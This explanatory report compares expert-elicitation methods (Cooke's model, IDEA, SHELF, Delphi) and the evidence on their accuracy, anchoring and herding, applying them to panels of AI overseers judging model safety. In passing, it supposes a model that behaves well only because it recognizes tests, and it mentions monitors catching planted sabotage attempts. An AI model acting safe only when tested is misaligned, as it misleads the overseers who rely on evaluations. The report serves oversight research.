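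These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated panelist, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bins 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*, and call the shares that actually occurred *s*. The mismatch between them is

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

summed over the four bins. It is zero when the shares match exactly. With *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates 2*N* × *I* and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the resulting p-value: roughly, the probability that a perfectly calibrated panelist would do at least this badly by chance. High scores are good, and analysts often treat a score below 0.05 as a failure.

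Here are three panelists who each answered ten seed questions. The first two rows come from Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, and the third is invented.

| Panelist | Below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
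| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Panelist 3 is overconfident, since six of the ten true answers fell outside intervals that should have contained nine. Panelist 2's intervals did contain nine, but the true answer never exceeded this panelist's median, which suggests a habit of guessing too high. But a true answer exactly equal to the median counts in the bin below it, so a panelist whose medians were exactly right nine times out of ten could also get the low calibration score of 0.003.

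A panelist could score well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow intervals. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the calculation. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains all the panelists' numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10% on each side. If *r* is the share of that range that each bin occupies, the information score for one question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*). On a range from 0 to 100, a panelist who answers 5, 10 and 20 scores about 1.5. One who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, because those numbers spread the probability evenly over the range. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

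A panelist's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Anyone below a cutoff gets no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the seed questions. Calibration usually dominates the weighting because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. Even if panelist 2 had twice panelist 1's information score, panelist 1 would still receive over 99% of their combined weight.

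The model can give one expert nearly all the weight. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalyzed, all 15 scored experts had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the least badly calibrated of them received 98.2% of the weight. AI overseers would find it hard to present such a result as a joint verdict, and the institutions with almost no weight might refuse to sign it.

The calibration score also treats the seed questions as independent. If the answers to several of them share a cause, one surprise can make a well-calibrated panelist wrong on all of them. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Ten seed questions about tests of a single AI model would have the same weakness.

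Analysts can apply Cooke's weights to IDEA's second-round answers by rescaling every interval to 90% and treating the best estimate as the median. The rescaling formula is least reliable for this use. It could make a cautious panelist's intervals too narrow, which would reduce the panelist's weight because of the analyst's error.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 76 of 78 studies that Hemming and colleagues cite in their weighting paper, but those studies used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an earlier comparison for this, because good results on the seed questions may not carry over to other questions. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights.

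### Seed questions about harms that have never happened

Seed questions are useful only if they resemble the real ones. Hanea and colleagues advise using the same format and requiring the same kind of thinking, because skill at one task may not transfer to another. Jiang and colleagues prefer IDEA to Cooke's model for rare diseases partly because doctors know so few quantities that could be used in seed questions. Good seed questions are even harder to write for AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, describes new failure modes that are difficult to list in advance, capabilities whose growth can suddenly change the risks, and sparse historical data.

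An analyst could still write questions about related facts, such as how many planted sabotage attempts a monitor caught last month or how a model will score on a test next week. Good answers would show that a panelist understands monitors and tests, but not that they can judge how a missed attempt turns into a disaster, which also depends on the model's aims, the people who might intervene and the defenses outside the company. The workshop report makes a similar point about benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), which show whether a capability exists but not how likely or harmful its use would be.

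Unequal access to information can also distort scores on seed questions. At OpenAI, METR works from monitoring records that Transluce may never see. If those records contain the answer to a seed question, METR's panelist will score well for having read it. To prevent this, the analyst would need seed questions whose answers don't exist until the panelists have submitted their estimates.

Even good seed questions are a poor test of how well panelists judge very small probabilities, because 15 questions are too few to check a claim of 1 in 1,000. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a calculation that it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 between panelists' calibration. Weighting panelists equally is therefore the sensible default for questions about catastrophe. Overseers could still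 use seed questions to find out whether the group is overconfident about monitors, and to choose between averaging bounds and pooling distributions.

### SHELF, where the group agrees on one distribution

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, also begins with private judgments, but the panel itself produces the final answer. In the version that Williams and colleagues describe, the facilitator trains the experts in probability, and the experts disclose their expertise, evidence and any vested interests. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles for the quantity. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers, shows the group all the curves and leads a discussion of why they differ.

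The group then agrees on one distribution. Experts who disagree can rarely all adopt the same belief, so the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing their evidence and hearing the discussion. For example, an institute that privately expects 20 missed attempts could accept that such an observer would expect 12. The facilitator reads out what the distribution implies, such as a 1 in 10 chance of more than 30 missed attempts, and the group adjusts it until the implications seem right.

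This last check is an advantage over IDEA. A group that looked at the interval from 35 to 45 in the earlier example would notice that neither camp believed it. But SHELF doesn't collect a second set of private estimates, so a government that compared the first estimates with the agreed curve couldn't tell whether a panelist had changed its mind or given way to a forceful colleague.

The evidence doesn't settle which method is better. Williams and colleagues found that SHELF did best in a comparison with Cooke's model and equal weights, but only three experts took part. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to compare IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's model reliably. In practice, cost may decide. Jiang and colleagues rejected SHELF for rare diseases because it requires a face-to-face meeting and the experts live in different countries. Government institutes for AI testing are also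 spread across countries, though they could afford the flights. However, SHELF asks experts to agree on what an impartial observer would believe, and the public may mistake that number for the institute's own opinion.

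## Are structured panels more accurate than averages or ordinary meetings?

A government that wants one judgment from several overseers has two easier options than a structured panel. It can average their private estimates, which takes an email and a minute of arithmetic, or it can hold an ordinary meeting. A structured panel might be more accurate than the meeting but no more accurate than the average, in which case its weeks of feedback and discussion would be wasted.

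Experimenters have to compare structured panels with averages and with ordinary meetings separately. Many also compare the panel's answer with its typical member's. Panels do well on that test even if the structured procedure is useless, because individual errors partly cancel in any average.

### The early Delphi experiments

Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews earlier experiments. Delphi panels were more accurate than plain averages of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two.

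Delphi's 12-to-2 record against averaging is unlikely to be due to luck. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would come up about once in 77 tries. Delphi's 5-to-1 record against meetings is weaker evidence, because chance would produce a split at least that lopsided more than once in five tries. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two of the meeting studies because they had not measured accuracy on numerical questions. That leaves 3 to 1, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The common belief that Delphi beats a meeting therefore rested on very few experiments.

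A tally like this also counts a tiny advantage the same as a large one, and a study of four groups the same as a study of forty. A government can't use it to estimate how much accuracy it would gain.

Rowe and Wright were also cautious because laboratory versions of Delphi often differed from what its inventors had in mind, a point raised in the replies to Sackman too. In RAND's 1968 experiments, for example, university students answered almanac questions, which are factual questions with answers in a reference book. Some experimenters sent panelists only the group's numbers, without anyone's reasons, so a panelist who saw that the median was higher than her own guess learned very little about why. Rowe and Wright thought that a Delphi study closer to the original design might do better. That is plausible, but experts who trained together and read the same papers may make the same mistakes,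 so their advantage over students could be smaller than it looks.

One review found no consistent evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured methods. Graefe and Armstrong describe a 1973 experiment in which nominal groups did better than both Delphi panels and meetings, but two experiments in the early 1980s found no difference between nominal groups and Delphi. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, says that few validation studies exist and that many don't report the conditions under which the panels worked.

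### Four methods on the same ten questions

Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment includes both comparisons. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, nearly all with four to six members. Eleven groups held ordinary meetings, eleven used a nominal group format, eleven used Delphi and eleven traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the true answer. Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

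Members of the nominal groups estimated privately, talked, and estimated privately again, without making lists of ideas. This is close to what IDEA panelists do. The Delphi panelists also made two estimates, but in between they saw only each other's numbers and written comments.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Improvement on the average of members' first estimates (percentage points) |
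|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 | Not measured |

Delphi's average error was 22% lower than that of the meetings, but the differences among the four methods were not statistically significant. With eleven groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. On individual questions, Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two and significantly less accurate on none. The prediction markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Before the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong asked eight specialists to predict the results, and none expected meetings to beat any of the structured methods.

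Only Delphi beat the plain average by a statistically significant margin, and the margin was small. The Delphi panels' final answers were 3.6 points closer to the truth than their members' first estimates, but only 0.54 points closer than the average of those estimates. Averaging therefore accounted for roughly 85% of the gain, and the rest of the procedure for about 15%.

Even the 15% may be an overestimate. Graefe and Armstrong used the mean of the first estimates as their benchmark but took the median of the final ones as the Delphi and nominal groups' answers. A median is less sensitive to one wild guess. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from switching to the median, and a government could take the median of the first estimates without running a second round. Comparing the median of the first estimates with the median of the final ones would have separated the effect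 of the switch from the effect of the second round.

The setting probably favored meetings. The students were equals, and Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy. In a meeting of AI overseers, a small nonprofit might hesitate to contradict a government institute whose contracts it hopes to win.

Other studies have found mixed results on how much the format matters. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasts. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues with a crowd of about 5,000 people, in which a conversation of only a few minutes produced better estimates than any way of combining individual answers.

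### Did IDEA panels improve between rounds?

Tests of IDEA usually compare the first round with the second. For probabilities, researchers use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Panelists' scores can improve without the panel's answer improving. Suppose two panelists put the probability of an event at 30% and 90%, and the event happens. Their squared-error scores, where lower is better, are 0.49 and 0.01, for an average of 0.25. If they talk and both settle on 60%, each scores 0.16, so the average score has improved. But the average of their first estimates was already 60%, so a government that skipped the discussion and averaged those estimates would have had the same answer.

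For a panel of any size, the average of the members' Brier scores equals the Brier score of their average estimate plus the variance of their estimates. If discussion brings the estimates closer together without changing their average, the members' average score improves but the panel's answer stays the same. Testing whether discussion improves the panel's answer therefore requires comparing the score of the average estimate before discussion with the score of the average estimate after it.

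The largest body of data comes from the IARPA geopolitical forecasting tournament in which IDEA's developers refined the protocol. Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten forecast up to 155 events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Some participants were self-taught and others were intelligence analysts. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that most participants had better average Brier scores after discussion than before. These are individual scores, so they could have improved partly because participants' estimates moved closer together.

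Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, found that IDEA performed well relative to both an equal-weight average and a prediction market. Some of the differences were not statistically significant, and the study may have been too small to detect some important effects.

Participants who posted more comments and looked at more of the sources others shared had better scores. This fits the idea that discussion helps, but the more active participants may have been better forecasters from the start. Participants gave narrower ranges after discussion, but those with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate.

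Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, measured how groups' answers changed between two rounds. They asked 76 people about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature and the number of starfish, and randomly divided them into eight groups. After withdrawals, each group had five to nine members who completed both rounds. The researchers could check the answers to 13 of the 14 questions. They couldn't check the one about stranded turtles because the monitoring agency changed how it collected and reported the numbers during the study.

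The questions had different units, so the researchers put them on a common scale. They rescaled each question so that the lowest best estimate anyone gave became 0 and the highest became 1. If *x* is the true answer on this scale and *b* is the estimate, the error is

|log₁₀[(1 + *x*)/(1 + *b*)]|,

averaged over the questions. For a typical group, this error fell from 0.031 in the first round to 0.027 in the second. When the truth is near the low end of the scale, that means missing by about 6% of the full range of estimates instead of about 7%. The typical individual's first-round error was 0.042, or about 10% of the range. As in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, averaging accounted for most of the gain.

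Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate. When a group's average changed on a question, it moved toward the truth only 52% of the time. The groups still improved overall because the changes toward the truth were larger than the changes away from it. One participant, for example, corrected an estimate of starfish density from 60 to 0.6. Discussion may therefore be most useful for catching blunders, although a median also guards against them, as the previous section showed.

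The groups' uncertainty ranges improved more clearly. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, without becoming wider on average. An overseer's upper bound may matter more to a release decision than its best estimate, so the improvement in ranges could be the more valuable gain.

**Replication forecasts.** In the repliCATS project, panelists predict whether a published finding in social or behavioral science will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-day workshop where five groups of five people all judged the same 25 findings. For each finding, participants had about 15 minutes of private study and 15 minutes of group discussion. Other teams had already repeated all the studies, so the organizers asked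 anyone who knew a result to stay out of the discussion of that finding.

Participants' Brier scores fell by 0.03 on average, from a starting range of 0.127 to 0.251. Of 625 individual estimates, 254 improved by an average of 13 percentage points, 121 worsened by an average of 11, and 250 stayed the same. These are again individual scores, so they don't show how much the groups' averages improved.

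The average of all participants' estimates was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings, or 84%. Earlier prediction markets were right about 71% to 86% of the time, and simple surveys 58% to 86%, on the collections of studies these findings came from. The comparison is rough because Wintle and colleagues selected only findings that other teams had tested with large, sensitive studies, and such findings may be easier to predict.

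In 2026, researchers released the results of a much larger test, the SCORE program, which the US defense research agency DARPA had funded. PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) describes a project with 865 researchers and a sample of 3,900 papers, in which about half of the attempted replications succeeded. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, repliCATS panels predicted 76% of outcomes correctly and a prediction market 78%. Both figures use the measure on which each method scored best, so they are probably a little too high.

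The panels clearly did better than random guessing, which would have been right about half the time. But traders in a market did about as well without a facilitator to lead a discussion of each paper. A government could reasonably choose between the methods on other grounds, such as the written record of reasons that a panel leaves and a market price doesn't.

None of these studies fully isolates the effect of discussion. In the tournament and the reef study, everyone who estimated twice also saw the group's estimates and could take part in the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. An experimenter could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to revise their estimates alone, after seeing the group's numbers, or after a full discussion.

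### Do performance weights help?

Performance weighting could improve on an equal-weight average if some panelists are reliably better than others. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Hanea and colleagues tested this in the IARPA tournament by grouping the best forecasters from one year together the next year, without telling them. This group did better than the others in every year that had one. The differences were not statistically significant, but they were consistent enough that past accuracy probably helps predict future accuracy.

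It gives less evidence of how much the weights improve a panel's answer. The previous section's figure of 76 wins in 78 studies comes from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke made a fairer comparison by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the result on the rest. Hanea and colleagues report that performance weights beat equal weights in 54 of 73 studies in this comparison.

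That is still a good record, and much too lopsided to be luck. But weighting lost in about one study in four, and the held-back questions came from the same set of seed questions as the ones that determined the weights. They were probably more like those seed questions than like the questions the panel had met to answer.

Hemming and colleagues found a modest benefit from weighting experts by performance in judgments about the Great Barrier Reef. With linear pooling, weighted and equal-weight intervals were about equally reliable, but the weighted intervals were narrower by about 10% of the range of all the answers. For best estimates, the versions of Cooke's method that select the highest-scoring experts sometimes did worse than the typical individual. This is unsurprising, because Cooke designed the method to produce good probability distributions rather than good single numbers. The study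 used the same questions to set and judge the weights, so its results probably overstate the benefit.

In the tournament, applying Cooke's weights within the group of top forecasters gave only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement. According to the 2017 study of the same tournament, weights improved the groups' judgments. The gains from weighting therefore seem real but small, at least when the panelists are already good.

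Easier substitutes for seed questions work less well. Credentials and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to accuracy, as mentioned earlier, and in the reef study neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted it. A test of general knowledge does slightly better. Wintle and colleagues gave participants a 22-question quiz on statistics and research practice before the workshop, and each additional correct answer was associated with a Brier score about 0.006 lower after discussion. A difference of five correct answers therefore corresponded to the average gain between rounds.

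Good seed questions are also hard to find. Hemming and colleagues had trouble finding questions about the Great Barrier Reef that would resolve within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. An AI company produces new test results every week, so overseers might find it easier to write questions about monitors and evaluations.

### Facts that only one panelist knows

Discussion can combine facts that different people hold, which neither averaging nor weighting can do. Suppose four overseers all know the same three reassuring facts about a model, and each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. For simplicity, suppose that the facts are independent, that everyone starts from even odds, and that each reassuring fact doubles the odds that the model is safe while each worrying fact halves them.

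If four overseers start from even odds that a model is safe, they can all reach the same wrong estimate by each seeing only part of the evidence. In this example, all four know the same three facts, each of which doubles the odds, and each overseer also knows a different fact that halves them. Each overseer therefore reaches odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the model is safe. Someone who knew all seven facts would apply three doublings and four halvings and reach odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. Averaging the overseers' estimates gives 80% whatever the weights, so it can't correct the error.

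In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When everyone read all the facts, most groups chose him. Stasser and Titus also introduced an arrangement that psychologists call a hidden profile, in which they told everyone about his weaknesses but divided his strengths among the members. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him, although their members had all the facts between them and were free to talk.

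The result held up when Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They also spent far more of their discussion on facts that everyone already knew.

Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it in a meeting. A fact that all four overseers know then has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance. The chance that all four worrying facts come up is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. People also tend to argue for the choice they favored when they arrived, and in a hidden profile that choice is wrong.

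Structured methods should help if they bring out each overseer's evidence as well as its estimate. If a Delphi facilitator sent back only numbers, the four overseers would learn that everyone had said 80%. They would have no reason to change their estimates, and the facilitator would record perfect agreement. An IDEA facilitator who focused on sharp differences between estimates would find none to discuss. A facilitator who asked for written reasons would do better, because each overseer would have to write down its evidence before knowing what the others thought. Turn-taking in a nominal group serves the same purpose.

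Facilitators should therefore ask every overseer for facts that the others may not know, even when the first estimates agree. A joint safety verdict may be most dangerous when the overseers are all mildly reassured for the same reasons but each has a different worry that they haven't shared.

There is little direct evidence on how well structured formats bring out facts that only some panelists know. Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, so their experiment may have understated what a panel can add to an average. They expected structured methods to be substantially more useful when panelists can tell each other something new, but they didn't test this.

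The notes that participants wrote for Wintle and colleagues offer some evidence that structured discussion can bring out relevant facts. One participant lowered an estimate from 75% to 40% after hearing evidence against a study's premise and learning that the study had run several tests on existing data. Another went from 70% to 50% after the discussion drew attention to a mismatch between the sample size and the reported statistics. Both could probably have found much of this in the paper. A third was impressed that a colleague had seen the same pattern several times in her own data, which the others could have learned only from her. The workshop had no ordinary meetings for comparison, so these facts might have come out without the structure, and no one can count the facts that participants kept to themselves.

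### How much do these tasks resemble judging an AI system?

Replication forecasts are probably the closest match to AI oversight. The panelists read a report by people with an interest in its conclusion and predict whether an independent test would confirm it. An overseer who reads a developer's safety report has a similar task. In the workshop, however, everyone could read the whole paper. AI overseers have access to different evidence from one another, so they have more to gain from discussion than the panelists in these experiments, provided their contracts let them share what they know.

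Replication research also shows that experts can err in the same direction. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier project in which experts predicted whether five findings in cancer biology would replicate. The experts expected replication in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the five findings replicated. Averaging could not have corrected optimism that most of the experts shared. Discussion would have helped only if someone had contrary evidence and the others took it seriously.

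The probabilities are also very different. About half of the SCORE replications succeeded, but an overseer may have to decide whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 5%. That difference has little effect on Brier scores. If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who says 5% will score on average only 0.0016 worse than one who says 1%, which is about one-nineteenth of the improvement between rounds in the repliCATS workshop. A panel could therefore do well in every test described here and still be wrong by a factor of five about the probability of a catastrophe.

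The participants in these studies also had little to lose. Most were students or volunteers, and no institution had to defend their answers in public. Hanea and colleagues caution that discussion may work less well where people seek status or guard information. AI overseers may do both, because they compete for access and funding and have signed confidentiality agreements.

Overseers can check with little extra work whether discussion makes their panel's average more accurate. Delphi and IDEA both keep the first estimates, so for any question with a known answer, such as how many planted sabotage attempts a monitor caught, the facilitator can calculate how far off the average was in each round. If the second average is no closer to the truth over a few dozen questions, the overseers could skip the discussion for questions of that kind and spend the time gathering evidence.

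## Do independent first estimates and anonymity prevent anchoring and herding?

Independent first estimates and anonymity reduce anchoring and herding but don't prevent them. In Delphi and IDEA, panelists' independence is protected because they make and revise their estimates in private, don't know who gave which answer, and can receive reasons as well as numbers. But a panelist can still anchor on a number that everyone saw before the first round, or follow the majority without knowing who is in it.

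### Anchors in the briefing file

A private first estimate stops panelists from anchoring on each other's estimates, but it doesn't stop them from anchoring on a number in their briefing file. Suppose a company's monitors would catch 70 of 100 sabotage attempts, and four overseers working only from their own evidence would estimate 60, 66, 74 and 80, which average 70. But the developer has sent them a briefing file in which the monitors caught 90 of 100 attempts, most of them clumsy, and each overseer moves halfway toward 90. The estimates become 75, 78, 82 and 85. The average rises to 80 and the gap between the highest and lowest halves, although no overseer has seen another's estimate.

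Some movement toward 90 might be justified if the tests were realistic. The facilitator could measure the dossier's effect by asking for one estimate before sending it and another afterward. Holding back background material until after the first round, as Hemming and colleagues advise for IDEA, achieves much the same without an extra questionnaire. Neither precaution works for numbers the overseers have already read in published reports. For those, the facilitator can only ask each overseer which reports they have read and note the answers next to the estimates.

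### Anonymity and the visible majority

People follow a group partly to avoid standing out and partly because they think the others may know something. Anonymity removes most of the first motive but not the second. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people gave obviously false answers after learning that everyone else disagreed with them. When Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated it in 1955 with anonymous answers, people still conformed, though significantly less.

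Anonymity could therefore help a small nonprofit disagree with a government institute. But if the nonprofit learns that four of five panelists put a risk below 2%, it may still conclude that it has missed something.

In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) found that students strongly influenced each other even under complete anonymity, including on questions that anyone could solve by logic. They asked 52 students five multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Between attempts, the students saw only how many of the people they were connected to had chosen each answer. The students earned 10 tokens for a right answer, 6 for "I am not sure" and nothing for a wrong one, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

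The groups did worst on questions that many people answer confidently but wrongly. One example was how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5. Overseers face a similar problem when a model behaves well only because it recognizes tests. Most of the panel may confidently judge the model safe, and anonymous feedback would then pressure the few who doubted it to agree.

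The size of the majority matters too. Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, analyzed five Delphi studies in which mental health professionals judged which aspects of patients' lives are relevant to treating schizophrenia. Before the third round, each of the 628 panelists saw their own previous answers and the percentage of the panel that had called each item relevant. Panelists changed only 11.2% of their ratings. Support for an item usually grew in the next round if at least 75% of the panel had called it relevant, and usually fell otherwise.

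The averages that Barrios and colleagues report imply that, for items with at least 75% support, panelists reversed about 46% of the ratings that had gone against the majority and about 4% of those that had agreed with it. Some of this difference would have appeared without feedback, because a dissenting rating is more likely than an agreeing one to be a slip that the panelist corrects on a second look. The studies can't show how much, because they had no control group that rated the items again without feedback. They also had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so the changes may have made the list better or worse.

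Barrios and colleagues suggest that support for the less popular items may have fallen because they had told panelists to keep the final list as short as possible while covering patients' main needs. Items without strong support were obvious ones to drop. Asking AI overseers for a short list of hazards could have the same effect. If only two of five overseers had seen the evidence for a hazard, they might drop it after learning that the other three had not listed it.

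### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Delphi's critics and defenders can both cite the same well-known experiment on what happens when people see each other's estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, each in a separate cubicle. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times each, such as how many murders the police registered in 2006 (198). Between attempts, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the last two. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not for agreement.

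When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error fell only slightly. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's estimates. On average, a range built outward from the middle of the 12 estimates had to include about one more estimate on each side to contain the true answer.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a more encouraging result in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. Some worked in groups of 40 called decentralized networks, in which everyone was connected to the same number of people. They made three estimates, and before the second and third they saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to.

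In these groups, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. In a control group, people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's, and their average did not become more accurate.

Other groups had a centralized network, in which one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The spread of estimates fell by almost the same amount, 42%, but accuracy did not reliably improve. The group's average moved toward the central person's estimate, so it became more accurate when that estimate lay in the direction of the true value and less accurate when it didn't. An evaluator whose report all the others read first has a similar influence. A facilitator can prevent this inside the panel by releasing all the estimates at once and without names.

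Sample size probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Becker calculates that Lorenz's Zurich experiment was too small to reliably detect an improvement of the size he expected, and the slight fall in error there is consistent with a small real improvement. The shape of the network does not explain the difference, because Lorenz's students also had equal access to each other's estimates.

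The questions and the way of averaging also differed. Some of the Zurich students had no idea of the right order of magnitude. The students' first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometer, but the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which was 132 on that question. But as feedback they showed the ordinary average, which was usually far too high, while the geometric mean was a little too low. Seeing the high average led students to raise their estimates, which moved the geometric mean closer to the truth, so even the slight improvement in Zurich was partly luck. In seven of Becker's 13 trials, the answers were percentages, which limited how far off an estimate could be.

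Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including these two. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting when their first estimates included a few extremely high ones. Those few estimates distort an ordinary average, and an influential member, even one chosen at random, is unlikely to have made one of them.

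Exchanging numbers also failed to improve accuracy in a larger test. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020), people in 100 groups of 20 saw one another's estimates and revised their own four times. The group's average improved in only 45 of the 100 groups, about what chance would produce. These experiments show that exchanging numbers reliably brings estimates closer together but does not reliably make the group more accurate.

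The Zurich experiment also shows a drawback of anonymity. A few students entered absurdly large estimates for fun, to see how far they could move the group's average. The researchers removed those answers from the analysis. A panelist with a stake in the verdict could skew the average less obviously, which is a reason to send panelists the median instead of the mean.

### Do less accurate panelists move more?

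Delphi's defenders argue that convergence should help if panelists who are wrong revise more than panelists who are right, because the average will then move toward the truth. Suppose the true answer is 60 and two panelists estimate 60 and 80. If each moves 10 toward the other, the average stays at 70. If the first moves up by 2 and the second moves down by 14, their estimates become 62 and 66, which average 64.

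In the 2017 experiment, people with larger errors revised more, with a correlation of 0.41. But they also tend to start further from the group, so they have further to move. After Becker allowed for this, the correlation was 0.25. The decentralized groups whose accurate members held firmest also improved the most. In the later test with 4,000 people, groups again improved when their accurate members held firmer and got worse when their inaccurate members did, but too few groups had accurate members who held firmer to produce an overall gain.

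Confidence may matter more than accuracy. In the experiment by Girard and colleagues, people who answered correctly at first were right about 90% of the time in later attempts. About half of those who began with "I am not sure" were right by the end, compared with a quarter of those who began with a wrong answer. This is an argument for letting panelists say they are unsure, which Khodyakov and colleagues advise against.

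Experience is also a poor substitute for accuracy here. Barrios and colleagues found that neither professional experience nor demographic characteristics significantly explained who changed their ratings. Results differ in the earlier studies they cite, some of which found that panelists with more relative expertise changed less.

People can learn when to hold firm if they often find out whether they were right. AI overseers get this feedback on their judgments about monitors and tests, but not about catastrophes. An overseer who refuses to change an estimate of catastrophic risk may have better evidence or may just be stubborn, and the facilitator has to ask for the evidence to find out which.

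### Numbers or reasons

When panelists see each other's reasons, they can judge the evidence behind a majority view as well as the size of the majority. If four overseers estimate that the risk is low and all cite the same test by the developer, the fifth can treat this as one piece of evidence instead of four. If the fifth saw only the numbers, they would look like four separate opinions.

Rowe and Wright found in a 1996 study, which Barrios and colleagues summarize, that panelists changed their answers less after receiving reasons than after receiving statistics such as the median. A panelist who sees only a median has no grounds for changing except that others disagree, so fewer changes could be an improvement if those that remain are better founded. Hanea and colleagues conclude from later research that feedback should include the panelists' reasoning if judgments are to improve and not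 just converge.

Exchanging reasons can also spread mistakes, especially when a few people do most of the talking. Becker and colleagues compared their 100 groups that exchanged numbers with another 100 groups that spent three minutes in an online chat. The average estimate became more accurate in 54 of the chat groups. It improved in 69% of chat groups where most members' first estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the truth, compared with 40% where most were on the opposite side. In groups that exchanged only numbers, the side most members started on made little difference.

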